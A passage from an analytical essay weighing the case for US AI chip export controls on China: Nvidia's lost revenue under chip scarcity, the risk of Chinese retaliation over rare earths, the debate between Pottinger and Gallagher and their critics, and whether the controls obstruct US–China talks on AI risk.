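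A year later Nvidia was still buying supply as fast as it could. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Rising costs had also led Nvidia to revise its pricing, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These are signs of scarce inputs, but they also suggest that production can grow and that a Chinese order would delay an American one rather than cancel it. The January 2026 cap on H200 exports to China limits that delay but does not remove it.

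If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, Chinese orders displace American ones, as Pottinger says, but a ban costs Nvidia very little because someone else buys the chips. If Nvidia has spare capacity, a ban costs it significant revenue, and sales to China take nothing from American customers. Neither Pottinger nor his critics can therefore consistently claim both that chips are scarce and that the ban seriously reduces Nvidia's revenue. The evidence from late 2025 onwards is closer to the first case, which on balance helps Pottinger.

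### The American companies that compete with Chinese AI

Nvidia's interests differ from those of some other American companies. The AI developers and cloud providers that Pottinger wants to protect from Chinese competition are also Nvidia's largest customers. He and Tobin extended the argument to manufacturing in 2025, objecting that Nvidia was designing a Blackwell chip for China that would strengthen Chinese factories and robotics. They quoted Michael Wessel of the United Steelworkers, who asked "whether jobs are being traded away", but gave no estimate of the jobs at risk. The US government has not allowed Blackwell sales to China.

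Pottinger and Tobin make a more detailed case about AI developers in *How China Is Stealing America's AI*, an essay published in September 2026. They say American companies will spend roughly $700 billion that year on data centres, chips and computing power. Those companies need to earn enough from their models to pay for the next ones. Chinese open-weight models undercut them, which Pottinger and Tobin attribute to theft as well as ordinary competition. Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash now use models such as DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, which American executives had barely noticed before 2025.

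American AI developers lose revenue this way, but other American companies gain. Airbnb gets a cheaper model. If it runs that model on an American cloud service, the cloud company earns revenue, and so does the chipmaker, usually Nvidia. Some of the revenue the developers lose then moves to other parts of the American industry, and customers save some of it through lower prices.

It is also unclear how much chip controls can help. The models that Pottinger and Tobin name all spread while the controls were in force. An American company that downloads an open-weight model supplies its own computing power, so a shortage of chips in China does not stop it from using the model. A chip ban also does little to prevent copying. American developers have accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and the obvious remedy is to control access to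 the better model. The controls can make Chinese models worse or delay them by limiting the compute for training. Tencent and Alibaba's own researchers say that this limit matters, so the argument has some force. It supports the controls more as a way to slow Chinese competitors than as a defence against theft.

### Retaliation

Beijing can also hurt American companies that have nothing to do with chips. On 9 October 2025 it announced rules requiring foreign companies to get its permission to trade goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. Ten days earlier the United States had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Under the truce Trump and Xi Jinping reached on 30 October, both governments suspended their new rules. Critics can reasonably take this as proof that retaliation works,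 since Washington suspended an export control in return for relief.

Pottinger told Amna Nawaz of PBS on the day of the truce that the Chinese rules would have started an escalating conflict and probably a global recession. He was glad of even a fragile truce and relieved that Trump had not given away advanced chips to get it. But he said the United States had far more leverage than it had used. It could cut China off from less advanced semiconductors too, which he called "our nuclear option". He also argued that a Leninist dictatorship that finds a pressure point will keep pushing on it.

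If he is right about that, selling chips would bring only a short pause before Beijing asked for something else. His answer is less reassuring for American manufacturers, because by his own account the country will need years to build other sources of rare earths, and its supply problem is urgent. A threat to cut off ordinary semiconductors may deter Beijing, but if it doesn't, carrying it out would harm many more American companies than the present controls do. This danger is a reason to secure rare earths before adding large new controls, but Pottinger does not say how he would time the two.

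The same dispute divided the administration a year later. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump agreed on 5 November 2026 to act against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick warned this "will start a trade war with China". Others in the room answered that China was already doing what he feared. Their account relies on unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department disputes part of it. The rule on remote access took effect two weeks after the meeting, so there has been little time to see whether Lutnick was right.

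### The interests of the participants

Huang wants to sell chips, and Caputo and Curi say that Nvidia lobbied hard for the H200 decision. AI companies have an opposing interest. Anthropic, which has publicly supported the controls, would gain from weaker Chinese competitors and less competition for scarce chips. Pottinger runs a geopolitical advisory firm, and demand for such advice probably rises when relations with China are bad. Nothing suggests that he profits from a chip ban in particular.

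Both sides have attacked their opponents' motives. In August 2025 Pottinger and Tobin asked whether Trump would be remembered for causing a second "China shock" for the sake of Nvidia's short-term profits. In a podcast interview the next month, Huang said of China hawks in general that the label was a "badge of shame" and that what they were doing was not patriotic. Pottinger was milder on PBS, saying of Huang's wish to sell everywhere, "who can blame him".

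A speaker's interest in the outcome is a good reason to discount claims that listeners have to take on trust, such as Huang's market share figures and Nvidia's assurance that Chinese orders did not affect its other customers. It matters much less when others can check the reasoning, as they can with the argument that a ban costs Nvidia little during a chip shortage. Some of the best evidence also comes from Nvidia when it had a reason to say something else. While Huang was telling politicians how much the Chinese market was worth, the company was telling investors, whom it may not legally mislead, to expect rapid growth without that market.

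Caputo and Curi report that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, and the analyst Nick Patience wrote in November that the Justice Department was still investigating the company. Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned, without giving a reason. Reuters expected his exit to affect export policy because he had pressed for access to China and was close to Trump (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026). Huang denies that Nvidia knowingly diverted chips. If investigators showed otherwise, the size of Nvidia's lost sales would not change, but Congress would have good reason to distrust the company's promises about where its chips go and to require the tracking that customers could not evade by giving a false address.

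## Do the controls prevent talks with China on AI risk?

Some critics worry more about whether the United States and China can still discuss the dangers of AI than about Nvidia's sales. Pottinger's best-known dispute over diplomacy, in 2024, was about China policy as a whole. Chip controls were a small part of it, and he and one of his leading opponents agreed on them.

### The call for victory

In *No Substitute for Victory*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Pottinger and Gallagher (2024) argued that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of managing it. Mike Gallagher was then the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He and Pottinger said that managed competition was a method and not a goal, and that the Biden administration had come to treat meetings with Chinese officials as ends in themselves. They compared this approach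 to détente, the American effort to stabilise relations with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which in their view only encouraged Moscow. They said Ronald Reagan succeeded because he rebuilt American strength and put pressure on the Soviet economy before he negotiated in earnest with Mikhail Gorbachev.

They proposed cutting off China's access to Western technology and holding intensive talks with China only when both governments could see that the United States was stronger. They praised Biden's chip controls of October 2022 and wanted similar bans for quantum computing and biotechnology. They hoped for a China free from communist dictatorship, but ruled out "forcible regime change, subversion, or war".

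They commented only briefly on AI talks. They listed a new dialogue on AI among the benefits the Biden administration claimed for its diplomacy, and added that Beijing was already using the technology against Americans by spreading fake images and propaganda on social media. That propaganda is a reason to doubt Beijing's sincerity, but it doesn't show that talks about accidents or nuclear weapons would be useless. They also argued more broadly that Americans cannot solve problems with Xi Jinping and should hold out for a leader who behaves less like an enemy. Reagan took office four years before Gorbachev did, and a wait that long would be harmful with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

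### The critics' replies

Foreign Affairs published three replies and a rejoinder that summer as *What Does America Want From China?* (Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, 2024). Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council, warned that escalation could run out of control if Beijing concluded that Washington wanted to end Communist Party rule. The rivalry would then become a matter of survival for China's leaders, he argued, and they would have little reason to hold back. He also warned that a crisis might come before the United States had rebuilt its defence industry, and that allies would back away from a policy they thought irresponsible.

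Doshi wanted what he called "tactical reassurance", in which American officials would meet their Chinese counterparts face to face and explain what a new measure was and wasn't for. He expected this to stop each side from misreading the other, but not to settle their fundamental disagreements.

Doshi, who does not criticize chip controls themselves, points out that the administration had tightened its semiconductor controls and set up the first screening of American investment in China over the previous year, while diplomacy with China intensified. He objects that Pottinger and Gallagher tie such measures to an unlimited goal.

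Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar then at Cornell, and James Steinberg, a deputy secretary of state under Barack Obama, objected to the pressure itself. They said outside pressure is as likely to strengthen an authoritarian government as to weaken it, because its leaders can appeal to nationalism. The United States would then face a Chinese leadership more secure at home and unwilling to cooperate on shared concerns. Weiss and Steinberg count the management of "potentially destabilizing new technologies" among those concerns, and none of the replies comes closer to discussing AI risk. They accept "firm, measured steps" against particular Chinese actions but do not say whether chip controls qualify.

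Paul Heer, formerly the US intelligence community's senior analyst for East Asia, thought Pottinger and Gallagher had misread what China wants. He argued that Beijing is ruthless in seeking power and wealth, but wants a stable world in which to do so and is not trying to destroy the West. Pottinger and Gallagher had quoted Xi telling Vladimir Putin in 2023 that they were driving changes unseen for a century. Heer replied that the English version was a translation of a Russian translation of an offhand remark. If he is right about Beijing's aims, China's leaders have their own reasons to want talks on shared dangers.

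### Pottinger and Gallagher's rejoinder

Pottinger and Gallagher replied to Heer that they had checked the recording and that Xi's original Mandarin meant what they had taken it to mean. That resolves Heer's point about the translation, but a single remark is weak evidence of a grand plan.

Pottinger and Gallagher replied to Weiss and Steinberg that cold wars are indeed dangerous, but that Xi had already started one. Weiss and Steinberg had written that China's economic troubles and American efforts to become more competitive had created a window for calmer relations. Pottinger and Gallagher took this as support for their own theory, borrowed from the historian and Reagan adviser Richard Pipes, that communist dictatorships are less aggressive when worried than when comfortable. They answered Doshi by quoting his own book, in which he wrote that China had repeatedly gone back on its tactical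 concessions.

Their use of the "window" is the best argument in the rejoinder, because it suggests that a wider American lead could make Beijing more willing to talk. But the rest of their account fits Pipes's theory badly. They say that China's economy is in a crisis like the Soviet Union's in the early 1980s, and also that China is underwriting wars in several regions. According to Pipes's theory, the crisis should have made Beijing more cautious. They could reply that Biden's diplomacy restored Beijing's confidence. But if they can explain aggression by diplomacy and restraint by pressure whatever the state of China's economy, it is hard to see what evidence would count against their view.

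They had a similar exchange with the columnist Fareed Zakaria, who called a hawkish China strategy "a big mistake" in The Washington Post on 5 May 2024. As they summarise his column, he argued that tensions had calmed, that China was too large and too tied into the world economy for a Reagan-style policy, and that allies would not follow. They replied there three days later, in *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), that tensions had not calmed, since China was supplying Russia's war in Ukraine. They noted that the CIA had put the Soviet economy of the mid-1970s at 57% of America's, not far below the 65% or so estimated for China, and that Western Europe had also resisted Reagan before following his lead.

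The comparison of size doesn't answer Zakaria's point about integration, and Pottinger and Gallagher concede that China trades vastly more with the United States than the Soviet Union ever did. Their objection that Zakaria had not accounted for the downsides of doing nothing is stronger.

### Can Washington hold back China's AI and discuss its dangers?

The narrower objection is that Beijing will not discuss shared dangers with a country that is trying to hold back Chinese AI, even if that country does not want to change China's government. Chinese officials who know the United States wants China to stay behind have good reason to suspect that a proposed safety limit serves the same purpose. In 2026 there were three main answers to this objection.

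Chinese officials have asked Washington to loosen the controls. Doing so would remove a grievance that, as Finer recalls, Beijing ranked alongside Taiwan. But Washington would be making a concession before getting anything in return. Beijing could walk out at any time, and Chinese companies would keep the chips if the talks failed.

Washington could also keep the controls and leave them out of the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took roughly this position in November 2026, when he said that an understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. This approach lets the governments agree where their interests already coincide, but it works only if Beijing is willing to discuss AI risk separately from the controls.

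Chris McGuire, whose chip estimates Pottinger uses, wants the US to tighten the controls and keep them off the agenda for talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he accepts that the two countries will eventually need to cooperate, since both would suffer if, for example, terrorists used an AI model to develop a biological weapon. But he estimates that China is only about eight months behind, and says it will refuse any limit that gets in its way as long as it thinks it can catch up. He argues that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would expect superior American models to catch any cheating.

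This argument about AI talks is McGuire's, not Pottinger's. Both men want to negotiate from strength, but McGuire would open a narrow dialogue with Xi's government now, while Pottinger and Gallagher wrote of holding out for a different kind of leader.

McGuire cites China's long refusal to accept serious limits on its nuclear weapons as a sign that it would not negotiate honestly about AI. But the United States had many times more warheads throughout those decades, so being far behind did not lead China to negotiate. McGuire could answer that a small nuclear arsenal is enough to deter an attack, whereas a country with weaker AI has no such protection. He also says that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify today, but does not explain how better models would change that. And a United States with a two-year lead might see little need to accept limits on itself.

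His Cold War example gives more support to those who want talks soon. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Western governments were restricting technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout, and Gorbachev's rise was more than twenty years away. McGuire argues that it took a near-catastrophe, which China has never had, to produce the agreements, but the restrictions on technology sales did not prevent the agreements.

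### The record of talks

American and Chinese officials have now discussed AI under several different sets of chip rules.

| Date | American chip controls | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | The 2022 rules, which Biden tightened in October 2023 | Biden and Xi agree on a dialogue; officials meet once, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | The same rules; curbs on high-bandwidth memory follow in December | Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons |
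| 2025 | Trump bans the H20 in April and allows it again that summer | The dialogue does not resume |
| September 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales case by case and withholds Blackwell | Officials discuss AI within trade talks; Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote access take effect | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans in military decisions, according to Bessent |

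The Geneva meeting is the best evidence for the objection. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, says the Americans sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. He has an interest in how people remember those talks, but his account also counts against his own policy, because it shows how hard it is to keep the controls off the agenda. Xi still agreed six months later on human control of nuclear weapons, though that was easy to agree on because it doesn't limit how either country develops AI.

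More than two years passed between the Geneva talks and the next round. The return of H20 sales in the summer of 2025 did not quickly lead to progress, as it might have if the controls had been the main obstacle.

Talks resumed after Trump had also approved H200 sales to China. He met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two summits produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks. That September, officials held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade consultations makes it easier for either side to exchange safety commitments for concessions on tariffs or chips, which McGuire had warned Washington not to allow.

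During Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to hold another round of AI talks in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said the channel should let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fears that without shared criteria one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

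Bessent also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release, which China's public summary did not mention. But Gilad Abiri proposed such checks as the dialogue's next topic in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November 2026. The article's caption still described the next round as due in November, and a week earlier the governments had not announced a date, so it is unclear whether the round took place on time.

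Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November tested the objection directly, because the rule on remote access took effect that day. Xi went ahead with the meeting and greeted Trump at the airport. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military field in which the two governments would give up the advantages of AI.

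The new understanding may require less than it seems to. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of "major" operations, and an army could keep a person involved while using AI for most of the work. Xi did call for the two countries to keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, so Washington, like Beijing, is reluctant to accept limits.

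### How much the controls explain

Chip controls have not made talks impossible. Biden tightened the controls a month before Xi agreed to the first dialogue, and Trump tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing does break off talks when it wants to punish Washington. It suspended military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, but it did not call off the Shenzhen meeting over chips.

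The order of events cannot show whether the controls helped or hurt the talks, because too much else changed at the same time. A new American president wanted a trade truce and a series of summits with Xi. AI models also became much better at hacking in 2026, which gave both governments more to fear. Someone who favours loosening the controls can point out that the dialogue returned after Trump approved the H200, but McGuire can reply that China was still short of chips at that point. Few H200s had reached the mainland by then, so it is hard to know how big a concession Beijing considered the approval to be.

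The controls may even encourage Beijing to attend while making the talks less useful. McGuire says that China has long sought an AI dialogue because it hopes to gain access to American technology. If so, China's attendance is little evidence of its interest in safety, and what its delegation will discuss is a better test. So far the two governments have agreed to communicate and to keep humans in charge of certain decisions. They have not announced, under either tight or loose controls, any limit on what either country's companies may build.

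Weiss and Steinberg's warning is harder to test, because neither Biden nor Trump adopted the goal that alarmed them. Trump calls Xi his friend, and Bessent says the United States does not want to separate the two economies. Beijing has shown that it will talk to a government that withholds chips. That does not show how it would treat a government that also announced it was waiting for the end of communist rule, and Doshi's argument about restraint is strongest in that case.
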